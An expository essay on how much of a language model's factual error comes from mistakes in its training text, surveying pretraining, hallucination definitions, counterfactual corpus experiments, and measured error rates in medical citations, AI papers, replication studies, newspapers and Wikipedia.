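# How much of a language model's factual error comes from errors in its training text

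## What it means for a model to inherit an error

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which words are likely to come next. Its developers train it to make these estimates using a very large body of text, the corpus, most of which people wrote. People make mistakes, so the corpus contains false statements, misreported sources and faulty references. Some of a model's factual errors come from these mistakes and some do not, but the two kinds are hard to tell apart because they look the same in the model's answers.

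### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes training in stages. Developers first collect text and clean it, removing duplicates and some harmful material. They then pretrain the model, which is a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called its weight. The training software runs a passage through the network, compares the network's predictions with the words that follow, and adjusts the weights so that those words would get a higher probability next time. Repeating this for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, produces a base model.

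Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next word in the corpus. The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. The formula doesn't take into account whether the text is true, so training on a web page that says a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck makes the model more likely to produce that claim, just as training on a correct sentence makes it more likely to produce something correct.

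A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it examples to reproduce, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect what people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer passes a check. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), this later training removes some of the misconceptions and conspiracy theories that a base model copies from its corpus. It can also add new mistakes, since people write many of the example answers and many of the answers that the scoring relies on.

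### Factual errors, outdated statements and inherited errors

A factual error is a statement that was false when it was made. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, produced one when it answered a medical question with "Coughing can help stop a heart attack." *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) includes that answer and many like it.

A model can give a wrong answer without inheriting an error if its training text was correct when written but is now outdated. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose corpus ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That was true when the corpus ended, but by the end of 2024 the right answer was Paris.

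A quotation error occurs when the work cited for a claim does not support it, even if the claim is true. In January 2020, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people during the bushfire season, and charges against 24 for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports that Facebook posts turned this into a claim that 183 arsonists had been arrested. An article that cited the police update for 183 arson arrests would contain a quotation error.

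An inherited error is a false statement that a model makes because its training text contains it, and would not make if the text had been correct. A likely example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. Retraction Watch (2025) reported a guess by the engineer Alexander Magazinov that the phrase came from software misreading a two-column article from 1959. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. Witzenberger told Freethink, in *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not*, that models older than GPT-3 do not produce the phrase. His team's search of the training data pointed to Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many companies train on. This is good circumstantial evidence that the error was inherited,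 but not proof, because the older models differ from GPT-3 in many ways besides their training text.

Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods in general. Bang and colleagues use it only for output that is inconsistent with the training corpus or the user's input, so a falsehood copied faithfully from the corpus does not count. Whether a hallucination rate includes inherited errors therefore depends on the definition used.

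### Where an answer marked wrong can come from

A model's answer can be marked wrong on a test for five reasons, two of which lie outside the model and its training text.

The answer key may be wrong. Lin and colleagues showed an outside checker 100 of their questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the checker disagreed with the key on 7% of them. A second person answered 250 questions, and 6% of those answers were false according to the key. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these mistakes were the outsiders' own, but Bang and colleagues later found incorrect answers in the key too. A key can also be correct but too narrow. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, examined 1,592 factual prompts that their model had got wrong according to the key. For 28.5% of the answers marked wrong, their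 search of the corpus found a passage supporting the answer. Many of these answers were right, so they were not inherited errors. For example, Ricky Gervais is both a comedian and an actor, but the key gave his job as "comedian", so the model's answer of "actor" was marked wrong.

A grader, whether a person or a program, can make mistakes even with a perfect answer key. Tian and Rizoiu could not just search their models' answers for the name of a capital city, because one answer can name both the right city and the wrong one. Chang and colleagues used a program to decide whether a passage supports a fact, and when they checked samples by hand, they found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. Errors of that size matter a good deal if the quantity being measured is only a few per cent.

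A model can inherit an error by repeating a falsehood in its training text. Lin and colleagues used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that the training text makes likely. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of superstition or misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models mostly did worse than smaller ones of the same family, as would be expected if larger models fit their training text more closely. But Lin and colleagues acknowledged that odd wording in a question could also produce a false answer, even if the falsehood wasn't in the training text. The 58% figure also comes from a single 2020 model, the largest version of GPT-3, on questions the researchers had designed to make it answer falsely.

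A model can also err when its training text contains the truth. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643, an error it is very unlikely to have copied from a web page. For factual questions, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used 4 million responses from 13 models to separate facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but fails to recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the leading models, had stored 95–98% of the facts in the test. Many errors that researchers had attributed to missing knowledge were failures of recall, and the models corrected a substantial fraction of them when allowed to work through intermediate steps before answering. If a model has stored a fact, its training text presumably contained that fact, so these errors are unlikely to be inherited.

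Finally, the corpus may be silent and the model guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper proves that something like this must happen even with an error-free corpus. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound is roughly

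error rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus,

minus terms that are small for a large corpus and a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its text. Facts that appear once serve as a gauge of how many never appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus occur a single time, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, with every birthday in the corpus correct. A model could escape by answering "I don't know", but tests discourage that. Where a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than an admission of ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed score in this all-or-nothing way.

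### In the corpus, or because of the corpus

Finding a model's false statement in its training corpus is not enough to call the error inherited, because the model might have produced the same falsehood without it, from a guess or from scattered, half-related passages. Experiments on true facts show how loose the connection can be between what the corpus states and what the model outputs.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models twice, once on the full text and once without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mention only one half. On Wikipedia text, accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% of 3,221 facts. On a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, it fell by 3.7 points, from 18.8% of 601 facts. These net figures understate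 the effect somewhat, because the second model also got some facts right that the first had missed. The model trained on the full Wikipedia text got about 660 facts right, and the model trained on the filtered text missed 261 of those. It still got the other 400 or so right, though it may have learned some of them from sentences the filter missed, since no filter catches every way of naming a thing.

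Chang and colleagues gave a trained model one extra training step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. Passages found by keyword search raised it by 0.83% on average. Passages chosen by a mathematical estimate of influence raised it by 2.11%, though fewer of them stated the fact and many only mentioned one of the names in it. This mismatch between the passages that state a fact and those that most affect the model's answer shrinks as models grow, but it was still present in their largest model, which had 8 billion weights.

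A falsehood can also affect a model when the training text doesn't assert it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training models on documents with clear signs of being false still shifted their answers towards the false content, and that the warnings weakened the effect only for the most outlandish claims. A search for a myth will also find pages that debunk it, because they contain the myth.

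What would settle the matter is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's predictions change when training omits a particular document. For inherited error the better comparison is correction, because omission may leave the corpus silent and the model guessing. An error is inherited, then, if it would disappear once someone corrected the false documents and left the rest of the training alone. Training involves chance, so in practice one compares rates:

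inherited part = rate of the false answer with the original corpus − rate with the corrected corpus.

A model can inherit an error from false documents even if they are not the only cause. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rewriting History* that a controlled edit to the training text only has to change a behaviour measurably, not eliminate it, to show that the text is a cause. They replaced documents in one stretch of a model's pretraining and ran that stretch again. When they removed the documents that mention both terms of a fact, the model learned fewer of the facts it had originally picked up in that stretch, but its accuracy on them stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Repeated runs on identical text also gave different results, so a single retraining is limited evidence.

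Tian and Rizoiu ran nearly the comparison that the definition requires. They further trained an open model on the misleading bushfire posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs of each. In each run, they used 12 prompts to request summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. By the formula, the inherited part is 12 answers in 36, or a third, although nobody can identify which 12. The three runs on the false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 of the 15 answers, so the figure is rough. Only seven of the 15 contained the number 183; others had 133, 13 or 18. Searching the corpus for the exact false sentence can therefore miss inherited errors as well as find spurious ones.

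### Two rates that count different things

The bushfire passages made up 1.76% of the text in that extra training, and the false claim appeared in 42% of the answers. The second figure can't be calculated from the first. A corpus error rate is the share of statements or references in a set of documents that are wrong, while a model's error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong, which depends heavily on the questions chosen. Chang and colleagues' model completed only 32.4% of prompts correctly on a collection of 1.2 million facts, but many of those facts were obscure, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of its corpus was false. A model's error rate can also be lower than its corpus's, since a model may answer correctly even when some of its documents are wrong. This depends largely on whether those documents make different mistakes or repeat the same one.

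The first step in estimating the inherited share is to measure how often the training text is wrong, separately for scientific papers and for the web. The second is to check the answer key, so that its mistakes do not count against the model. The third is to examine errors in references separately, because copying a wrong year from a human bibliography is a different error from citing a paper that never existed. The fourth is to trace false answers to documents. The last and hardest step is to estimate how much of the error in the text the model learns in training.

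## Measuring errors in scientific papers

Scientific papers are a convenient place to start measuring errors in training text because they cite sources for many of their claims. Anyone with access to a cited work can check whether it supports the claim. Medical researchers have done this for tens of thousands of claims since the 1980s, and researchers in other fields have rerun published analyses or repeated whole studies. These checks produce several error rates, but none of them measures the share of scientific statements that are false.

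### How researchers check a citation

A citation is a place in a paper's text where the author points to a reference to support a claim. Medical researchers call it a "quotation", even when the author paraphrases. To measure quotation errors, they choose journals, draw a random sample of references from recent articles, obtain each cited work and compare it with the sentence that relies on it. In the more careful studies, two people do this separately and settle their disagreements. The researchers grade each citation as supported or as a minor or major error.

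*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives examples of both major and minor errors. In one major error, a paper cited an article for the claim that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the article was about treatment and contained nothing about causes. In another, a paper reported that blood levels in its human subjects were below those usually associated with kidney failure, citing a study of rats poisoned with lead, whose kidney trouble persisted after the lead in their blood had fallen to normal. The minor errors include "42 patients" for 42 abscesses in 40 patients, and a statement that retinol in the blood had no association with cancer, when the source had found this only for breast cancer.

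Raters don't always agree, and simple percentages of agreement are misleading because most citations are fine and two careless raters would agree on most of them anyway. Researchers therefore report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) found seven studies with published kappas, which averaged 0.73. If two raters each mark 17% of citations as wrong, a kappa of 0.73 means that they agree on about 92% of citations, compared with about 72% by chance. Minor errors are harder to agree on. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review, found only one study with separate kappas for major and minor errors, and its kappa for minor errors was 0.26.

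### Why the published rates differ

Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies covering 32,074 citations published from 1984 to 2022. They estimate that 16.9% of citations in medical papers are wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0%), with major errors in 8.0% and minor errors in 7.8%. The total also includes secondary citations, such as citing a review article instead of the original study it describes. This credits the wrong people, but the review may well support the claim. In the 18 studies that counted secondary citations separately, the combined rate of these citations was 5.3%.

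The error rate has not improved in four decades, and it varies widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas's prediction interval implies that a new study of the same kind would probably find errors in 5% to 46% of citations. The confidence interval is much narrower because it only describes the uncertainty about the average. Papers in more prestigious journals had slightly fewer errors, but the correlation is too weak to help much in choosing which papers to trust.

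Jergas and Baethge had arrived at 25.4% in 2015, and Mogull at 14.5% in 2017. Most of this difference comes from what the researchers divided by. Authors often cite the same reference several times in a paper, so a sample of 200 references may involve 400 citations. Many of the original studies counted wrong citations, divided by the number of references and called the result a percentage. Mogull recalculated the rates, and four of his studies had counted both references and citations:

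| Sample | Wrong citations | References | Errors per 100 references | Citations | Errors per 100 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, 1992 | 70 | 240 | 29.2 | 392 | 17.9 |
| Anatomy, 2001 | 52 | 199 | 26.1 | 272 | 19.1 |
| Orthopaedics, 2007–8 | 136 | 200 | 68.0 | 398 | 34.2 |
| Orthopaedics, 2009 | 73 | 249 | 29.3 | 408 | 17.9 |
| All 15 studies | 804 | 3,337 | 24.1 | 5,535 (partly estimated) | 14.5 |

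In 2025 Baethge and Jergas adopted the same approach. When they applied it to the 28 studies behind their earlier figure of 25.4%, they got 17.0%. So the fall from 25.4% to 16.9% between their two reviews doesn't mean authors have become more careful.

The correction may be somewhat too large. For 22 of the 46 studies, Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of citations, using an average of 1.56 per reference. Those studies have a combined error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the rest. Without the adjustment, their rate would be about 20%, close to that of the other group, as one would expect if some of them had checked only one citation per reference. Baethge and Jergas consider their own figure more likely too low than too high.

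Definitions have a smaller effect on the error rate. Mogull left secondary citations out of his rate where he could. When Jergas and Baethge did the same in 2015, their estimate fell from 25.4% to 21.5%. The choice of journals also affects the rate. The two orthopaedic samples in the table were checked with similar methods, yet the error rate in one is nearly double that in the other. Both samples included the American and British editions of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, and their rates for those editions were close, at 22.8% and 20.0% for the American edition and 15.8% and 16.2% for the British one.

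Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, emailed researchers a real paragraph that cited their work and asked for their opinion of it. Of the 2,648 who answered, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. The rate was 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences and 20.4% in engineering, but differences of this size could be due to chance. In a separate question, 6.5% said their article was unrelated to the claim and 1.6% said it contradicted the claim. The total of 8.1% is almost the same as the rate of major errors in medicine.

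The agreement is encouraging because the judges were the people who knew the cited work best, and they came from many fields. But only about 2% of those invited took part, probably because spam filters blocked many of the emails. Authors may also be touchy about their own work, or flattered to see it cited at all. The respondents were fairly tolerant, too. Of those who thought the citation oversimplified their article, 43.7% still called it appropriate.

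### Errors in the reference itself

A bibliographic error, such as a misspelled author's name or a wrong page number, makes a source harder to find but doesn't change what the paper claims about its subject. If a paper says that a drug lowers blood pressure but gives the wrong year for the trial, a language model trained on the paper might repeat the wrong year, which would be a factual error about a publication. The model wouldn't learn anything false about the drug from the mistake.

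In studies of quotation errors, raters mostly notice a bibliographic error when it stops them from finding the cited work. Jergas and Baethge removed such references from their calculations. Mogull reviewed a study of burns journals in which raters could not retrieve the cited article for 4 of 117 references (3.4%). The share of references that raters can't retrieve is a poor measure of bibliographic errors, because an article can be unobtainable even when its reference is correct, and a misspelled name rarely stops anyone from finding the article. It also doesn't distinguish garbled references from fabricated ones, which cite works that don't exist.

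### Mistakes in published AI papers

Authors also make mistakes in describing their own work, which a study of citations won't catch. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for these mistakes in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. Their checker, built on GPT-5, listed objective mistakes in each paper, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between the text and the tables, then rechecked the list to remove false alarms.

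The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Of the flagged mistakes, 54.0% were in mathematics or formulas and 31.4% in the text. Most were fairly minor, and a mistyped symbol in an equation is unlikely to lead a language model to say anything false about the world. Other mistakes could, such as one in a 2018 paper that described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as containing 30 million.

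Bianchi and colleagues then went through 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. If this holds for all the papers, the number of real mistakes per paper is

4.66 × 0.832 ≈ 3.9.

Across the 2,500 papers, that is about 9,700 real mistakes and nearly 2,000 false alarms. However, the 316 flagged mistakes used to measure precision came from 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one mistake serious enough to affect how a reader interprets the results. Only about 27% of all the papers had such a flag, and nobody measured precision in the rest. If it were only 60% there, the average across all the papers would be about 3.1 real mistakes per paper.

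The checker also misses mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If it finds the same share of natural mistakes, the true average is about 3.9 / 0.6, or 6.5 per paper. But planted mistakes may be easier to find than ones that a paper's authors and reviewers all overlooked. If the checker finds only 30% of those, the average is 13. So the number of missed mistakes is much more uncertain than the number of false alarms.

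This also makes the trend over time harder to interpret. Flagged mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the rise, because the count also went up when the checker read only the first ten pages. But the checker may detect a larger share of the mistakes in recent papers.

Even with a perfect count of mistakes per paper, we would need to know how many statements the papers make to calculate a corpus error rate, and Bianchi and colleagues didn't count them. Four mistakes are 1% of the statements in a paper with 400 statements, but 4% in a paper with 100.

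### Findings that are reported accurately but do not hold

A paper can be free of all these mistakes and still leave readers believing something false. It may describe its methods and results accurately, but the pattern in its data may be a fluke or appear only under the conditions of the study. The largest recent investigation of this is SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers tested claims from social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) describes three kinds of test: repeating the same analysis on the same data, trying other reasonable analyses of the same data, and asking the same question with new data.

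Repeating the same analysis is the closest of these to a search for reporting errors, because it shows whether the numbers in the paper follow from the data. SCORE researchers tried this for 143 papers and got the same result at least approximately for 74% and precisely for 54%. Missing information probably caused many of the failures. The rates were 91% and 77% when the original authors had shared both data and code, but 38% and 11% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

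*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce the results of 64 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. Starting from the final dataset, the teams fully reproduced the results in 58.2% of cases, partly in 32.8% and not at all in 9.0%. Starting from the raw data, they failed in 37.3% of cases, mostly because they couldn't reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned the data and decided what to exclude. So both here and in SCORE, the results of roughly one paper in eleven couldn't be reproduced even approximately with good materials. A paper can fail because of a few numbers, so this isn't the share of numbers that are wrong.

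To test whether other analyses would reach the same conclusions, at least five analysts worked independently on each of 100 papers. Of their analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% gave no clear result and 2% reached the opposite conclusion.

The hardest test of a published claim is to repeat the study with new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, using the original materials where they could. They got a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when each paper was counted once. The effects were also smaller, with a median correlation of 0.10 in the replications compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

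It is tempting to conclude that about half of these findings are false, but Tyner and colleagues warn against this. A real effect can fail to show up in a replication by chance, or because the new participants differ in some way that matters. A false one can succeed if both studies share the same flaw. How much this matters depends on the power of the replications, meaning the probability *w* that they detect an effect that is really there. If a share *t* of the original effects are real, and a replication of a non-existent effect succeeds by luck 2.5% of the time, then

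share of claims that replicate = *w* × *t* + 0.025 × (1 − *t*).

Tyner and colleagues calculated a median power of 99.6% for detecting effects as large as the original ones. If *w* is 99% and 55.1% of claims replicate, about 55% of the effects would be real. But the real effects may well be smaller than the published ones, and so harder to detect. If *w* is 70%, about 78% would be real. The same replication results are therefore compatible with either 45% or 22% of the effects being absent, even before considering flaws that an original study and its replication share.

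The measured replication rate also depends on the criterion for success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether the replication succeeded. When he combined the two, correcting for bias in the original, he could rule out a zero effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs, depending on the method.

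A failed replication casts doubt only on a paper's general claims, not on its description of what happened in the experiment. "The participants who saw the warning took fewer risks" may correctly describe an experiment that nobody can replicate, while "Warnings make people take fewer risks" is false if there is no such effect. Papers contain many sentences of both kinds, and textbooks and news articles tend to turn descriptions of experiments into general claims.

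### Why a quotation-error rate is not a rate of falsehood

A quotation error can involve a true claim, as the major error about alcohol did. Alcohol does raise the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the article cited for this claim was unrelated to it. A model that learned the claim from the citing paper would have learned something true. Conversely, an author who accurately cites a study that later fails to replicate makes no quotation error but may still pass on a falsehood.

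If *q* is the quotation-error rate, then

share of cited claims that are false = *q* × (share false among misquoted claims) + (1 − *q*) × (share false among supported claims).

The studies of citations measure only *q*, the quotation-error rate. If *q* is 16.9%, and half of the misquoted claims and a fifth of the supported ones are false, then 25% of cited claims are false, and two thirds of these false claims are cited accurately. If only 5% of the supported claims are false, the total drops to about 13%. The total can therefore be higher or lower than *q*, and it depends most on how many of the supported claims are false, because there are many more supported claims than misquoted ones.

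Adding or multiplying the SCORE replication rate and the quotation-error rate would give a number without a clear meaning, because they cover different kinds of claims. SCORE tested positive results from the social and behavioural sciences, while the best quotation-error rates come from medicine. Researchers also often cite other work for background facts that nobody would bother to replicate.

Whether a quotation error makes a sentence false also depends on the kind of error. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort incorrect citations into nine categories. In one of their examples, a source reports that 30% of participants had side effects, and the citing author writes that the study found 50%. That sentence is false even if the true rate is 50%, because it is about what the study found. In other categories, the source supports only part of the claim or contains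 nothing about it, and the claim may still be true.

Quotation errors matter more when someone asks a language model what a particular study found than when someone asks about the subject itself, because the model has usually seen many other documents on the subject. Baethge and Jergas raise the possibility that AI will pass on the quotation errors in the written record.

### A misquotation that almost everyone repeats

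An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If 17% of citations are wrong, authors might misquote every work about one time in six, in different ways, or they might report most works correctly and get a few wrong nearly every time, always with the same mistake.

Andreas Stang published a commentary criticising the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of observational studies in systematic reviews. Wakeling and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Stang and others examined how later authors had cited the commentary. In 98% of the indirect quotations, the authors wrongly presented it as supporting the scale's use. Stang and his colleagues concluded that the vast majority of these authors had not read the commentary.

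Copying is the most natural explanation. If the authors had read the commentary and misunderstood it independently, they would probably have made different mistakes, and many of the citations would be correct. Instead, almost all of them make the same reversal. Some of the researchers who answered Wakeling and colleagues' survey complained of authors "just adding a reference that another article has". Still, the 98% doesn't show who copied from whom, and some authors may have searched for the name of the scale and cited the first article that came up. Either way, someone who learned about the commentary only from these citations would see the wrong version about 49 times for every correct one.

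This is an extreme case. Wakeling and colleagues list other studies that each followed a single publication, with error rates from 7.8% for a guideline on combining brain-imaging studies to 50.7% for a paper whose descriptions later authors had turned into recommendations. Researchers often pick such publications because they have already noticed a problem, so these rates are weak evidence about the average paper. Baethge and Jergas left such studies out of their estimate for that reason.

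## Measuring errors in web pages, news and encyclopedias

A typical corpus contains far more than scientific papers, and much of the rest comes from the web. Researchers have studied errors in newspapers since the 1930s and in Wikipedia since the 2000s. Those findings are harder to turn into a corpus error rate than the findings for scientific papers.

### Why web text is harder to check than citations

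To measure errors in a web page, a checker first has to decide what counts as one claim, because most pages don't mark each claim and name a work to check it against, as a citation does. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains at least three claims. If only the year were wrong, the error rate would be 100% when counted by sentence, but 33% when the sentence is counted as three claims.

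To find errors in web text, a checker needs a reliable source to compare it with, and no single reference work covers local politics, car repair and celebrity gossip. Many sentences aren't factual claims, such as a novel's account of a murder or a reviewer's low opinion of a restaurant. If a page has no date, a checker often can't tell whether a statement is outdated or was wrong when it was written.

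Researchers deal with these problems by asking narrower questions. They ask the people quoted in a news story whether it is accurate, have experts review encyclopedia articles, and check whether a cited page supports a sentence or whether one article contradicts another.

### News stories checked by the people in them

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley took 1,000 articles from three local American newspapers and asked the people cited in them to look for errors. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, used the same method in 2008 and compared their results with an American survey Maier published in 2005. The people cited found at least one factual error, such as a wrong name, number or quotation, in 48% of 3,287 American stories, 60% of 504 Swiss stories and 52% of 154 Italian stories. Only 15% of the Italians replied, so the Italian figure is very rough.

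These are percentages of stories, and the percentage of wrong statements must be much lower. Slate describes a study by Maier in which the people cited found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. About half of the stories checked had no errors, so the average across all the stories checked was about one error per story. If a story makes 30 statements, about 3.5% of them would be wrong. Most of the errors were also fairly minor. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average severity was 2.8 in the American survey and 2.5 in the Swiss one.

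People who appear in a story know whether it quotes them correctly, but they may also object to accurate reporting that makes them look bad. In a 1982 study cited by Porlezza and colleagues, reporters often insisted that their work was accurate, and the researcher concluded that many alleged errors were differences of opinion. On the other hand, people are unlikely to report their own false statements. Those surveyed, many of them politicians, officials or business representatives, blamed misinformation from a source for only 1–2% of the stories with errors. In Ireland, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29, or 54%. This is close to the survey results, so people objecting to accurate reporting probably don't explain most of the reported errors.

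It is less clear whether newspapers have become less accurate. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl write that error rates have been rising, and Jonathan Stray reproduces a table by Maier in which the share of stories with errors rises from 46% in 1936 to 61% in 2005. But the 61% includes "subjective" errors, such as exaggeration and missing information, which researchers only began to count separately in 1967. The share of stories with factual errors rose from 46% to 48%.

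In the study that Slate describes, newspapers published corrections for only 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories, or less than 2%. Training text from newspaper archives will therefore usually contain the mistakes without the corrections.

Errors can also spread from one newspaper to many. Porlezza and colleagues describe German research that found that most factual errors in news agencies' coverage were already in the press releases the agencies had used. Another German study found that about 90% of agency news was correct, but that newspapers repeated the errors in the rest instead of correcting them. Such an error can appear in many newspapers, with few correct versions to offset it.

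A reporter's typing mistake is more likely to appear only once. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 121 involved wrong words, 79 wrong numbers and 30 longer phrases. In 49 cases, the writer had chosen a Japanese character with the right sound but the wrong meaning, given a number with too many or too few digits, or used the wrong unit, such as "per barrel" for "per gallon". Iwamoto and colleagues found only one mistake of these three kinds in 620 false answers from two collections used to test language models.

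If models often copied individual errors from newspapers, we would expect more than one example. This is weak evidence, because the models were answering different kinds of questions and one of the collections contains false answers that researchers deliberately induced. But it is what we would expect if correct statements elsewhere in the corpus usually outnumber independent errors.

### Newspaper articles written by AI

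Newer web text also contains errors made by language models. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran an AI detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 4.0% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers then reviewed 100 articles labelled human-written and 100 labelled AI-generated. Five of the human articles and 41 of the AI ones contained at least one hallucination, which the researchers define as a claim that is factually wrong or unfaithful to its source.

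The 5% is far below the 48% in Maier's survey, but the two studies counted errors differently, so the gap doesn't measure a change in newspapers' accuracy. An outside reviewer usually can't tell that a reporter misheard an interview, and the people Maier surveyed also reported misspellings and bad headlines. With only 100 articles reviewed, the true rate could also easily be 2% or 11%.

The difference between the human-written and AI-generated articles is more informative, because the same researchers reviewed both groups. If the rates hold for the whole collection, human-written articles with a hallucination make up about 4.5% of all articles (0.909 × 5%), and AI-generated ones about 2.1% (0.052 × 41%). Leaving out the mixed articles, about a third of the flawed articles would be AI-generated, although only about one in twenty of all articles is. So some of the errors a model learns from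 a recent corpus may have started as another model's hallucinations.

### Expert reviews of Wikipedia

The best-known expert review of Wikipedia, a 2005 comparison in *Nature*, found 3.85 errors per science entry in Wikipedia and 2.92 in *Encyclopædia Britannica*, according to *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025). As with the mistakes per AI paper, we can't convert these figures into a share of statements without knowing how many statements each entry contains. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) calls the comparison informal and points out that an article's quality depends on much more than its number of errors.

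Results for health information vary by subject. *Measuring Verifiability in Online Information* (2015) describes a study of Wikipedia articles on the ten most costly medical conditions. Nine of the ten articles had "statistically significant discordance" from the peer-reviewed literature. This is a count of articles, so it doesn't show that 90% of the medical statements were wrong. A 2020 review, *Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts*, describes one study that concluded Wikipedia was accurate but incomplete as a surgical reference, and another that concluded its drug information was too variable for professionals to rely on.

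None of these studies covers patient forums, supplement shops or alternative medicine blogs, where the error rate may be much higher. Researchers have also run experiments in which they add medical falsehoods to training data, but these measure what a model learns, not how common such falsehoods are on the web.

### Whether cited pages support Wikipedia's sentences

Wikipedia articles cite sources, so researchers can check the articles much as they check scientific papers. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, split sentences from 1,485 biographies into simple claims and had the language model GPT-4o-mini check each claim against the relevant text. In the main part of the articles, 26.5% of the claims they checked had no support in the publicly accessible sources cited for them. In the introductions, which usually summarise the rest of the article and often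 have no citations, 19.3% of claims had no support in the main part.

An unsupported claim may well be true. Many of the biographies rely on books and paywalled articles that the model couldn't check, and one citation at the end of a paragraph may cover several sentences. Some of the unsupported claims in the introductions were dates and places of birth and death that appeared nowhere else in the article. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2022) reports that citations that editors had marked as failing verification usually linked to very general web addresses, so the evidence might have been on another page of the same site.

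The judgements are also uncertain. When people checked 160 of the claims, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.54, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The 26.5% is higher than the quotation-error rate of about 17% in medicine, but medical researchers read the full cited work, so the comparison doesn't show that Wikipedia's editors are more careless.

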